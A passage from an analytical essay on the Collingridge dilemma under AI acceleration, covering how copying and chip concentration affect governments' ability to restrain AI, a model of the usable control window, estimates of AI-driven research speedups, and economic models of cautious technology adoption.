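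However, competitors sometimes pass up large gains. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* estimates that a large country could gain roughly $10 billion a year from geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to offset warming, yet no country has done it on a large scale. This is weak evidence about competition, though, because a country that cools the planet also cools it for its rivals, and restraint is harder when the first to act keeps the benefit.

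Expert dogmatism prolongs mistakes by hiding them. Collingridge thought that experts tended to be too optimistic and to serve the large organisations that commissioned their work. Besides the "Kehoe problem", he blamed unequal funding and official secrecy. He saw nothing wrong with scientists arguing for a cause as long as others could argue back.

Optimistic estimates can prevail even without someone like Kehoe. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts a related argument by the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about fisheries. When nobody is sure how many fish a sea can supply, political pressure favours the higher estimates, and fleets overfish despite laws meant to stop them.

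AI might weaken this kind of dominance by helping small groups check an official analysis cheaply. It would have helped less against Kehoe, whose authority rested on measurements that few others were making.

### Copying

Once someone publishes a design online, strangers can save it and pass it on, and the author cannot recall the copies. Control can therefore end on the day of release, before anyone has built anything with the design.

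A computer file is about as flexible as a technology can be by Collingridge's four features, because it is small and cheap, has no lead time, and needs no special infrastructure of its own. Anyone who regrets using it can stop at once, but a government that wants everyone to stop has to find every copy, which makes the decision nearly impossible for society to correct. Collingridge's preference for small, cheap units does not account for this possibility.

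*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) is the fullest recent study of how governments lose the means to restrain a technology. It is about AI, but much of its reasoning about copying applies to other technologies. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and he wants governments to keep the option of halting its development.

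Developers may need 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips to train a leading AI model, but anyone who has the finished model can run it on a few. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. A government needs to watch only the few sites large enough to train such a model before it exists, but would have to watch small computers everywhere after its release. Keeping the model private does not fully solve this, because training leaves copies on many machines and a developer who had deleted them all could not prove it to another country.

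Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option of restraint and rates how reversible each one is.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reversible | AI companies gain political influence; states refuse international inspection |
| Difficult to reverse | Society comes to depend on AI; chips spread too widely to track |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Developers find more efficient methods; someone creates or releases a dangerous model |

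These ratings are his judgements, and nobody has measured how reversible each item is. He rates dependence, the core of Collingridge's second premise, as easier to reverse than copying. All five items he rates almost impossible to reverse involve new knowledge or new software.

A government can often control a technology even when it cannot recall the design, as long as users still need a rare ingredient, a large plant or unusual skill. Chemists have known how to make tetraethyl lead since the nineteenth century, and governments never tried to suppress the recipe. They were able to remove lead from petrol because a few companies made the additive and refineries had to blend it into the fuel. In AI the scarce ingredient is advanced chips. A few factories make nearly all of them, using equipment from a few suppliers, and Barnett calls this concentration a "governance asset".

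Such assets can lose their value. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 40 in five years at the lowest rate, or three in two years at the highest. Progress in other fields need not match this speed, but such assets also lose value whenever a procedure that once required a specialist laboratory becomes available as a cheap kit.

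It is also hard to tell when control has been lost. Barnett says that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or knows a model's abilities before its developer trains it. Governments may discover the limit only after passing it. Collingridge's dilemma concerns ignorance of a technology's harms, but people can be just as ignorant of how much control they have left.

### Careful operators and small communities

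Edward Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that people have sometimes kept control of a dangerous technology without understanding its risks well. His main examples are civil aviation and nuclear power, though Collingridge thought nuclear power showed the dilemma at its worst.

Engineers cannot calculate the chance of a reactor meltdown with much confidence, because parts can fail together in too many ways. But they can add backup systems and train operators so that one failure does not lead to another. There are few reactors, technically competent organisations run them, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle. Parson calls this embedded precaution. It has worked well enough, though some of it is probably wasted because nobody knows exactly which safeguards matter.

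The record supports him. Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths from it rounds to zero, although the evacuation around Fukushima killed about fifty ill and elderly people. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident, and the United Nations projects about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. Coal-fired power stations in the United States caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone. Parson calculates that replacing them all with Soviet reactors would have saved lives even with three accidents like Chernobyl every year.

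He adds that a few decades may be too short to judge a technology whose worst accidents are so rare, and that controls on nuclear waste and on diverting material to weapons are far less precautionary.

This concerns a different kind of control from the French case, so the two don't contradict each other. France found it hard to change how many reactors it built, but it could still make each one safer. A small number of large, expensive plants is hard to abandon but fairly easy to inspect, while copied files are easier to abandon and harder to inspect.

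Having only a few manufacturers is not enough to keep a technology under control. Very few companies made the lead additive for gasoline, and they were technically competent, but they used their position to defend the product. The harm from lead was invisible for decades, and it fell on people who had no dealings with the manufacturers. An airline has a much stronger reason to take care, because everyone sees a crash and passengers can choose another carrier.

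Parson also thinks society has had strong control over risky scientific research, even where it knew least about the danger. Public agencies fund much of the work and can attach conditions or stop the money. Researchers in a field often know one another, so they can debate a risk in detail without much public drama. In the life sciences, work on recombinant DNA and on more transmissible viruses paused while experts assessed the danger.

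For ordinary pollution, he finds that control may even get easier with time. Those who want regulation often fail in their first attempt or two, but as the pollution grows, it becomes easier to show that it matters, and inventors demonstrate cheaper ways to reduce it. This reverses Collingridge's second premise, but only for harms that build up gradually and that nature can recover from, unlike an escaped pathogen, where regulators would not get a second chance.

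### Private firms, automated laboratories and home users

Parson's conditions for controlling research hold less well when private firms do the work, because public agencies cannot withdraw a grant from a company that pays for its own experiments. Parson still expects private researchers to follow the agencies' lead to a considerable degree, out of respect for their judgement. That seems likely for a firm that cares about its scientific reputation, but much less likely for one that is short of money and racing a competitor.

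Automating research weakens the influence of small communities of experts. Barnett notes that only a fairly small number of people can advance the leading AI systems, so a government that gathered them for a secret project would have trouble hiding it. Rules aimed at researchers would achieve far less if AI systems could do the research. The same should hold in chemistry or biology, where an automated laboratory needs fewer staff, leaving fewer people who might object to an experiment or tell an outsider about it.

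A technology is harder still to control when many people use it. Parson mentions gene-editing kits that cost about $200 and hobbyists who hope to create microbes at home. He sees only two choices in such cases: intervene earlier, in the research itself, or "give up, ride the wave, and assume it will all be fine". Once the tools are widespread, a government has to control what people do with them. That requires watching many people, which soon conflicts with their civil liberties. He suggests the history of gun control as a guide to how difficult this is.

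Tools without clear boundaries are particularly hard to regulate by law. Parson notes that researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research, because small technical advances took their work outside the legal definition. "AI tools for biology" would be at least as hard to define, since a broad definition would cover a student's homework helper and a narrow one would be out of date by the next version.

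A technology can gain users without becoming harder to control. Suppose a million people design molecules with an AI model that runs only on one company's servers. The company can refuse dangerous requests, keep records and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It can control a widely used technology much as an airline does, provided it has as strong a reason to be careful. If the company lets people download the model, it loses all of these powers over the copies. Control may therefore depend more on how the company distributes the model than on how many people use it.

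### Cheaper substitutes

AI may also make control easier by finding substitutes for harmful technologies. Technologies become entrenched partly because they lack alternatives, and a wide search might find some that researchers had dropped or never tried. If AI makes it easy to compare twenty refrigerants, a manufacturer has less reason to commit to the first one that works. Kuilman warns, though, that AI systems can reinforce existing choices, because the data they learn from are weighted towards what already exists.

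A substitute helps most if it fits the equipment people already own. Switching to a new fuel additive that works in existing engines taklittle more than a new supplier, whereas a new shape of electrical plug also requires new sockets. AI can focus its search on compatible substitutes, but sometimes none will exist.

Replacing a technology may be difficult even when a substitute is known. General Motors knew in 1921 that alcohol would stop engines knocking, but American drivers used leaded gasoline for decades. Weiss and Bonvillian, who study innovation policy, observe that the United States tends to "incubate the new rather than fix the old", and that its established industries resist innovation. Energy planning shows a similar bias. Research in New Energy World found that scenarios often relied on future breakthroughs and overlooked home insulation and public transport, which were already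 available.

Safer substitutes also don't prevent deliberate misuse. A safer pesticide can take customers away from a dangerous one because farmers only want to kill insects, but someone who downloads the design of a lethal virus to kill people has no use for a safer version.

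## How a speedup changes the time available for control

Faster invention makes the Collingridge dilemma worse if it shortens the time before people lose control of a technology by more than it shortens the time before they learn of its hazards. A technology that spreads sooner escapes control sooner, but people may also discover its hazards sooner. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, expected the dilemma to get worse. They argued that AI could speed up science, including work that makes dangerous pathogens easier to engineer, and that governments, which already struggle to anticipate a technology's effects, would then fall further behind. Whether they are right depends on what speeds up.

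### A model of the usable window

Count the years from the start of a technology's development. Let K be the year in which people know enough about a hazard to act, which opens the control window, and C the year in which the window closes. Institutions use up part of it, because they need some time to turn knowledge into working controls. This is the response time, R, and whatever remains is the usable window:

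usable window = C − K − R

Suppose K is 10, C is 16 and R is 4. The control window lasts six years and the response takes four, leaving two years to spare. A negative result would mean that controls arrive too late. These numbers are illustrative, but four years is not a pessimistic response time. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years just to pass, according to *The closing window for AI governance*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The American cuts to lead in petrol took thirteen years. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge expected the response time to be longest for large, inflexible systems.

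The table gives the original case and four kinds of speedup.

| What speeds up | K | C | R | Usable window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 16 | 4 | 2 years |
| Invention and hazard research, both twofold | 5 | 8 | 4 | −1 year |
| Invention twofold, but the harm still takes 8 years of use to appear | 9 | 8 | 4 | −5 years |
| Invention twofold, hazard research fivefold | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 years |
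| Hazard research twofold, adoption no faster | 5 | 16 | 4 | 7 years |

When invention and hazard research both run twice as fast, people learn of the hazard at the same stage of the technology's development as before. But the control window shrinks from six years to three, while the response still takes four. The break-even speedup is the original control window divided by the response time, (C − K)/R, which here is 6/4, or 1.5, and any larger speedup makes controls late. If institutions also worked twice as fast, everything would happen in half the time and they would have a year to spare.

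Some harms appear only after years of use. Suppose that in the original case, the ten years before people know of the hazard consist of two years of development and eight years of use, and that the years of use can't be shortened. Doubling the speed of invention then saves only one year of development, so K falls to 9, while C falls to 8. People learn of the harm a year after they have lost the chance to prevent it easily, so even an instant response would be too late. Such technologies are much more sensitive to a speedup, and in this example the usable window closes once invention runs about 1.17 times as fast.

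Faster hazard research can make up for faster invention, but only to a point. If hazard research runs five times as fast while invention runs twice as fast, the usable window is two years, as before. If invention runs four times as fast, C falls to 4. The response then takes all the available time, even if people know of the hazard on the first day. Beyond that speed, only a shorter response or a slower spread can help.

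In the last row of the table, AI speeds up the study of hazards but not the technology's adoption, so the usable window grows from two years to seven. This could happen wherever adoption depends on building factories, training staff or replacing equipment that still works. It's the most hopeful case, and it's probably common for ordinary industrial products.

With some technologies, there is never a time when people know about the danger and can still control it, so a speedup has no such period to shorten. If someone publishes a dangerous design before anybody has recognised the danger, control is lost on the day of publication, whether the design took ten years to produce or one. A speedup matters here mainly because it could make such cases more frequent.

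### When hazards queue

The model covers one hazard at a time, but institutions face many at once. For example, an office that can assess ten possible hazards a year could keep up with eight arrivals. If invention doubles and the office receives sixteen, its backlog grows by six a year. After five years, thirty hazards are waiting, and if the office takes them in order, a new one waits three years to be assessed.

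The wait delays K, so it shortens the usable window by the same amount. In the case where faster hazard research preserved two spare years, the queue would use up both in a little over three years. Each assessment takes no longer than before, so someone who timed only the assessments would miss the delay.

The office could hire more people, use AI to read files faster, or look at the most serious suspected harms first, although this sorting would miss any harm whose mechanism is still unknown. Twice as many inventions also might not bring twice as many hazards, since many of the inventions might be small variations on products the office already understands.

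### A century in a decade

A speedup of 1.5 would be enough to matter in this example, but MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a far larger one. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

In one thought experiment, all the discoveries and inventions made between 1925 and 2025 happen in the decade after 1925. The first people walk on the moon in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. If political events speed up too, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led them to take a different and much riskier course.

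If every process sped up equally, the same history would happen faster. But people do not think, talk or learn faster when research speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology advances at its real historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

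Leaded petrol shows what would happen if a technology spread faster but evidence of its harm did not arrive any sooner. The additive took roughly thirteen years from its discovery to reach 70 per cent of the American market. At ten times the speed, it would have taken about sixteen months, but children would still have lost the milk teeth that revealed the damage at the same age.

### How they reach the estimate

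Human research effort worldwide grows by about 4 per cent a year. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let developers run about 25 times as many equally able models each year as the year before. That is an increase of 2,400 per cent, about 600 times the growth rate of human research effort. While AI does only a small part of the world's research, this growth hardly affects the total. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers do, a point MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity, the total starts to grow at something like AI's rate. They expected parity within two decades and thought it could well come within a few years.

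More research effort doesn't bring progress in proportion. To allow for this, they use a formula from the economics of growth:

yearly growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is the research effort, measured as a number of researchers, and α is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for the way people who work at the same time sometimes repeat each other's work. They set it at 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for people finding the easy ideas first. They set it at 2.4, which means that each doubling of the level of technology cuts the growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve to about a fifth. History supports a reduction this large, since between 1930 and 2020 the effective number of researchers grew about twentyfold while the rate of progress stayed roughly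 constant.

With these values, technology grows by 1.25 per cent a year when research effort grows by 4 per cent a year. For technology to grow ten times as fast, research effort must first jump about 21-fold and then grow by 40 per cent a year, reaching roughly 620 times its original level after a decade. In their cautious scenario, where the number of training chips stops growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, AI research effort still grows fivefold a year after parity. Over a decade, this is a ten-million-fold increase which, by the formula, produces more than 300 years of progress.

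### Experiments and equipment

Research takes more than thinking. Chemists need reactors and samples, and a drug trial lasts as long as the patients take to recover or fall ill. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this objection and adjust their formula, splitting research effort into thinking, with a weight γ of 0.7, and physical work and equipment, with a weight of 0.3. The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of research spending. If physical work and equipment do not grow at all, thinking must first jump about 80-fold and then grow by 57 per cent a year, reaching around 7,000 times the original effort over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for 10,000 times, which is still far below ten million.

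The adjustment is less cautious than it looks. In this version of the formula, enough extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments. But if some experiments have to follow one another, adding more AI researchers eventually stops helping. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a different formula to capture this, in which each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the rate of progress. A ten-million-fold increase then makes progress about thirteen times as fast, even before allowing for easy ideas running out. They concede that their case is no longer clear under this formula.

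They reply that a century of progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could account for most of it even if medicine made no progress. They also argue that with so much thinking available, researchers could choose each experiment carefully, learn more from old data and run more tests in parallel, eventually with robots. AI researchers could also master many fields at once and work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes.

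Running tests in parallel and choosing them better would help with hazards too. The point about averages helps much less, because the average could rise tenfold while the control window for most dangerous technologies hardly changed. A century's progress in mathematics, for example, would raise the average without creating any new poisons to regulate. Control depends on the difference in speed, within a field, between invention and the discovery of harms. Slow experiments are a safeguard if they hold up the invention, but they make the dilemma worse if an AI system can design a product that works after a few days of testing and whose harms take years to appear.

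### What researchers measured in 2026

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) examined AI's effect on research using 15 million conversations with Google's AI model Gemini, a catalogue of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of scientists. Nearly half the scientists used AI every day. They reported saving almost seven hours a week on average and said they spent most of that time on more research. In a 40-hour week, this means doing the same work in about 33 hours, a speedup of about 1.2 times.

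If whole technologies sped up by that much, the model's original case would still have a usable window, but the window would only just close if the harm took eight years of use to appear. However, the figure is self-reported and comes from a study that Google co-led, and saving time at a desk does not necessarily bring a discovery forward. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, interviewed Codreanu about the survey of 637 researchers in Britain and the United States. Nearly half of them had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. AI was helping much less in the laboratory, as Hall also reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Like the overloaded office, these scientists have ideas arriving faster than anyone can check them.

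Studies of how scientists use AI suggest the same thing. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Ninety-eight per cent of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though they had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers and so were likely to be optimistic. For Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), economists examined about 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), they found that scientists used Claude most where it already performed well, and not on the problems they considered hardest.

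Counts of published papers suggest a larger effect. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reviews a study of 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before formal review. Authors who seemed to have adopted AI posted 36 per cent more papers on a server used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, 53 per cent more in biology and 60 per cent more in the social sciences. The study inferred adoption from the style of the text and could not show that AI caused the increase, since energetic authors may also be the first to try new tools. Some of the largest increases were among researchers who find it harder to write in English, which suggests that part of the effect is faster writing. Faster writing does not make inventions or hazards arrive sooner. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five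 ways to measure research productivity and notes that they do not rise and fall together.

The effect is much clearer in calculation. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) compares AI methods with conventional scientific computing, such as numerical simulation, and finds that AI more often matches or improves on the results with much less computing. The benefit varies widely between fields and is mixed in engineering.

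AI research has probably sped up more than most fields because its experiments run on computers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 working days of AI agents' effort for every day of human work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that by October the agents were completing, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI cautioned that its overall progress would probably lag behind such measures, because the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of its researchers' time.

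### The case for a small speedup

Sceptics can add that if a project spends half its time on design and half on tests, AI that makes the design instant only doubles the project's speed. To make a project 1.5 times as fast, AI has to remove a third of the total time. To make it ten times as fast, AI has to remove nine-tenths, including most of the time that people now spend on experiments, permits and construction.

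Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI's effect on its own development. They ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating with no increase in researchers or chips. This would happen only if each 1 per cent gain in the efficiency of algorithms helped researchers and their AI systems find further improvements more than 1 per cent faster. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the equivalent figure is well below 1 per cent, so those industries need ever more research to keep growing at the same rate.

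AI adds a second loop, because better algorithms produce better models, which help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since coding agents appeared, each point has raised productivity by about 9 per cent. This is a rough calculation from what engineers report, and the effect has been getting stronger, so Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. The result is evidence against MacAskill and Moorhouse's fastest scenario, which relies on such a loop. It has much less bearing on their cautious scenario, which does not rely on the loop but does require AI to reach parity and the supply of computing to keep growing.

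A stronger objection to the prediction of a century of progress in a decade is that AI might improve narrowly. Tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as proving theorems and optimising code, give AI systems plenty to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues describe a future in which AI rapidly gets better at these tasks, and so at improving AI, without a similar gain in the broader abilities that the rest of the economy needs. Mathematics would then advance much faster than work that depends on scarce data or slow checks. Results in 2026 fit this fairly well so far, with spectacular advances in mathematics and a growing number of untested hypotheses in other fields.

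Narrow progress would leave most control windows unchanged, but it could also hold back research on new hazards, because there is little data on them. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* warns that if AI draws scientists towards questions that computers handle easily, those who study important problems with little data will be at a disadvantage. There is some sign of such a shift. Tech Times' *AI Tools Boost Scientists' Output but Narrow Their Focus, Nature Study Finds* (2026) reports that researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers, on a narrower range of topics.

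AI checks may also be less independent than they seem. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites a study of leading models from four companies, which tended to make the same mistakes in chemistry and physics, with correlations above 0.8. The study's explanation was that the companies had trained them on similar texts. If a firm designs a substance with one model and screens it for danger with another, the second model may therefore repeat many of the first one's mistakes. For these reasons, hazard research is unlikely to speed up fivefold and keep pace with invention unless someone pays for the data and the tests.

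On the present evidence, AI has made science as a whole somewhat faster, though by far less than a factor of ten. But OpenAI's figures doubled in seven months, and forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's progress, so a measurement from this year is a poor guide to 2030. Even a modest speedup can close a control window that is only a little longer than the response time, so governments don't need to settle whether AI will bring a century of progress in a decade.

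### Whether technologies have an "early" and a "late"

All of this assumes that people learn of a technology's harm on one date and lose control of the technology on another. The philosopher Asle Kiran argues in *Responsible design* (2012) that this picture is too simple, because technology and society define each other and shouldn't be treated as separate things, one acting on the other. In *Does responsible innovation presuppose design instrumentalism?* (2012), he discusses a Dutch project on telecare, which lets nurses and doctors monitor patients at home. He concludes that designers should leave room for patients and staff to shape the technology as they use it, rather than try to settle every ethical question through technical requirements at the start.

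*Beyond checklists*, by Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek, gives an example of such shaping. Doctors gave heart patients a portable device to record heart rhythm disturbances during everyday life. Some patients did not use it at work or on public transport because they feared its beeps would reveal their heart trouble to everyone around them. No designer had intended this, and the device's use was still changing long after the design was finished. Kiran and colleagues therefore want assessors to accompany a technology through design, introduction and use. Assessors would keep asking how it could play a good part in people's lives, instead of giving a single yes or no.

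Collingridge had already answered a similar complaint. Genus and Stirling quote his 1985 reply that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". He also wanted people to keep monitoring technologies long after they became entrenched, which would make little sense if control ended on a fixed date.

Kiran's objection is right about most technologies, and the dates in the model are a simplification. But a speedup makes a slow response more expensive even if no date separates "early" from "late". Suppose the cost of changing a technology rises smoothly and doubles every two years. An institution that needs four years to respond then pays four times what the change would have cost at the start. If the technology spreads twice as fast, the cost doubles every year, and after the same four-year delay the institution pays sixteen times the starting cost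 instead of four.

The objection is weakest for dangerous published designs, because users cannot gradually find a better role for a design that a stranger has already copied to do harm.

Kiran's view gives a further reason to worry about speed for technologies like telecare. Shaping a device through use takes time, because patients have to live with it, find out what embarrasses or frightens them, and tell someone who can change it. AI could help an engineer redesign the beep in an afternoon, but patients would still need weeks to discover that they mind it. If a new model replaces the device every few months, patients may never learn what bothers them about any one model.

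## Learning from mistakes when some cannot be undone

The heart patients could find out that they disliked their monitor's beeps because the mistake was small and they could leave the device at home. Collingridge wanted societies to learn about their technologies in a similar way. Besides Popper, he drew on Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist who held that governments do best by moving in small steps and adjusting as the results come in. Aaron Wildavsky, another political scientist, had a similar view. *AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, quotes him as arguing that people cannot act at all if they must first know how everything will turn out.

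Trial and error works only if someone notices the error, survives it and can still correct it. People did eventually correct the error of adding lead to petrol, but only after decades of harm to people's health. Some hazards that AI might help create could kill everyone, or leave survivors unable to repair the damage.

### Mistakes that leave nobody to learn

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot protect humanity from its own extinction. People learned to manage earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents by living through many of them, and even the worst left enough survivors to try again. Extinction can happen only once, so nobody can study one case to prevent the next, and institutions can't get better at handling it with practice.

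A long period without a catastrophe is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A nuclear war between superpowers first became possible in 1949. If the chance of one had been 1 per cent in every year since then, the world would still have had a 46 per cent chance of avoiding one for the next 77 years. The absence of such a war is therefore only weak evidence that the yearly risk was much lower than 1 per cent.

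| Hazard | Would anyone be left to learn from it? | Could they undo the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in petrol | Yes, though the proof took decades | Mostly, but lead remains in the soil |
| Reactor accident | Yes | They could make other reactors safer |
| Engineered virus that kills millions | Yes | No, the virus and its design would remain |
| Mirror-image bacteria that spread worldwide | Perhaps not | No |

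Strictly, Bostrom's objection covers only hazards that could kill everyone, like the mirror bacteria, and very few technologies plausibly could. But the engineered virus is nearly as much of a problem for Collingridge, because survivors could not undo its release, although they would learn a great deal from it and could prepare for the next virus.

Despite this objection, people can still learn in other ways, such as through theory and the study of near misses. Collingridge favoured decisions that people can correct later, so he would also have had his own reason to avoid creating mirror bacteria, which nobody could undo. His approach helps less when a rival may take the step anyway, or when people don't yet know which steps are fatal.

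### When waiting brings evidence

Two economic models show how much a society should hold back while it is still learning. Both are about the adoption of AI, but the mathematics applies to any useful technology that may turn out to be harmful.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which every industry can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, the disaster happens at a random time, and some of the industries that have switched then cannot switch back.

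Let μ be the probability, as people see it, that a disaster is coming, and let λ be the rate at which it would arrive if it is. Every year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that there won't be one:

change in μ per year = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

People learn fastest when they are most unsure, at μ = 0.5, and someone who is already certain learns nothing. If the starting belief is μ₀, the belief after t quiet years is:

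μ = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

Suppose people initially see a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and λ is 0.1 a year. After ten years without a disaster, their estimate falls to about 8 per cent. If AI squeezes the same ten years of technical progress into one, people have the same powerful technology after only one year without a disaster, and they should still put the chance at about 18 per cent.

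This depends on λ staying the same. If researchers also learned about the danger ten times as fast, a single year would bring the belief down to 8 per cent. Acemoglu and Lensman treat λ as fixed and assume that learning doesn't depend on how many industries have adopted the technology. They defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses before a technology is fully in use.

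Years without a known disaster are also evidence of safety only if a disaster would have been noticed. The decades without much alarm over leaded petrol were not good evidence that it was safe, because its makers were paying for the research.

### Why a faster technology can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman next work out when an industry should switch. If the new technology suits every industry equally well, an industry should adopt it when:

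N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (D − 1) × N/(ρ − G)]

N and O are the output the industry would get this year from the new technology and the old one. On the right, μλ is the chance per year that disaster strikes, and η is the chance that the industry is then stuck with the new technology. The square brackets contain what society loses if the industry is stuck: the output the old technology would have produced, plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. D is the damage per unit of the new technology's output. Both losses continue forever, the first growing at the old technology's rate g and the second at the new one's rate G. Dividing each loss by the discount rate ρ minus its growth rate gives its present value.

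The gain on the left grows as the new technology improves relative to the old one, and μ falls with each year without a disaster, so every industry should switch eventually. The least harmful industries should switch first. Adoption should start slowly and speed up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement in a technology justifies faster adoption only at first. They assume that damage grows in step with the technology's abilities, so one that improves faster does more harm if it goes wrong. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so a delay of a few years matters less by comparison.

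In their example, the discount rate is 4 per cent and the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. If the new one grows by 2.6 per cent, a loss that starts at £1 a year and grows at the same rate is worth £71 today. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, the loss is worth £500. They also assume a 20 per cent starting belief, a λ of 0.05, an even chance of being stuck, and damage of one to five times output depending on the industry. Full adoption should then take about 40 years for the slower technology and almost 60 for the faster one.

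Working through their formula year by year shows that the faster technology should start to spread sooner, after about nine years rather than eighteen. But by year 40 it should have reached only about 30 per cent of industries, compared with 78 per cent for the slower one.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the discount rate. The growth rate of 3.8 per cent almost equals it, which makes distant losses enormous, and a different discount rate would give very different dates. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that faster adoption could become the best choice if regulation or something else prevented misuse. The more solid finding is that a technology's speed isn't in itself a reason to hurry when its harm grows with its ability and people can get stuck with it.

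Without regulation, firms will adopt a technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. If a technology for spreading disinformation is profitable for social media companies but ruinous for democracy, those companies have the most reason to adopt it first, even though they should wait the longest. Taxing each industry by the expected damage its firms don't bear would correct both problems. Where governments can't design such taxes, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries for a set period and letting other industries decide when to adopt it.

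### When harm shows only through use

Gans calls the learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning" because it needs no users. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) compares it with "learning by doing", in which harm becomes apparent only once people use the technology.

His model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses the share x of possible users who will adopt the technology. Each unit of use brings a benefit b per period and, if the technology is harmful, also damage d, which is larger than b. The planner initially believes the technology is harmful with probability μ. If it is harmful, people discover this by the end of the first period with probability x, so adoption by a tenth of possible users gives a one-in-ten chance of discovery. If they find no harm, everyone adopts in the second period. The planner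 multiplies second-period benefits and damage by a discount factor δ, which is slightly below one.

If people can abandon the technology as soon as they discover harm, the planner's expected payoff is:

x(b − μd) + δ[(1 − μx)b − μ(1 − x)d]

With a benefit of 1, damage of 4, a discount factor of 0.9 and a starting belief of 20 per cent, the payoff is 0.18 + 0.74x, so the planner should have everyone adopt at once. In this case, the expected benefit of early use exceeds the expected damage, and early use also reveals any harm.

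Early use can be worthwhile even if the planner expects to lose by it at first. Setting x to 1 and comparing the payoff with never adopting gives the highest belief at which full early adoption makes sense:

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

In the example, this is about 0.39. A planner who could learn nothing would stop at b/d, or 0.25. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 0.3 should therefore try the technology to find out whether it is harmful, provided they can really stop.

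If early users can't go back, discovered harm continues among them in the second period. This subtracts δμx²(d − b) from the payoff, and the best share is then:

x = [b − μd + δμ(d − b)] / [2δμ(d − b)]

In the example, this comes to about 0.69. The January 2024 draft misprints both formulas. Its cut-off has d − δb as the denominator, which would give 0.61, and its formula for the best share has a different numerator, which would give 0.94. The formulas here follow from Gans's payoffs.

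| Share who adopt early | Payoff if they can go back | Payoff if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.38 |

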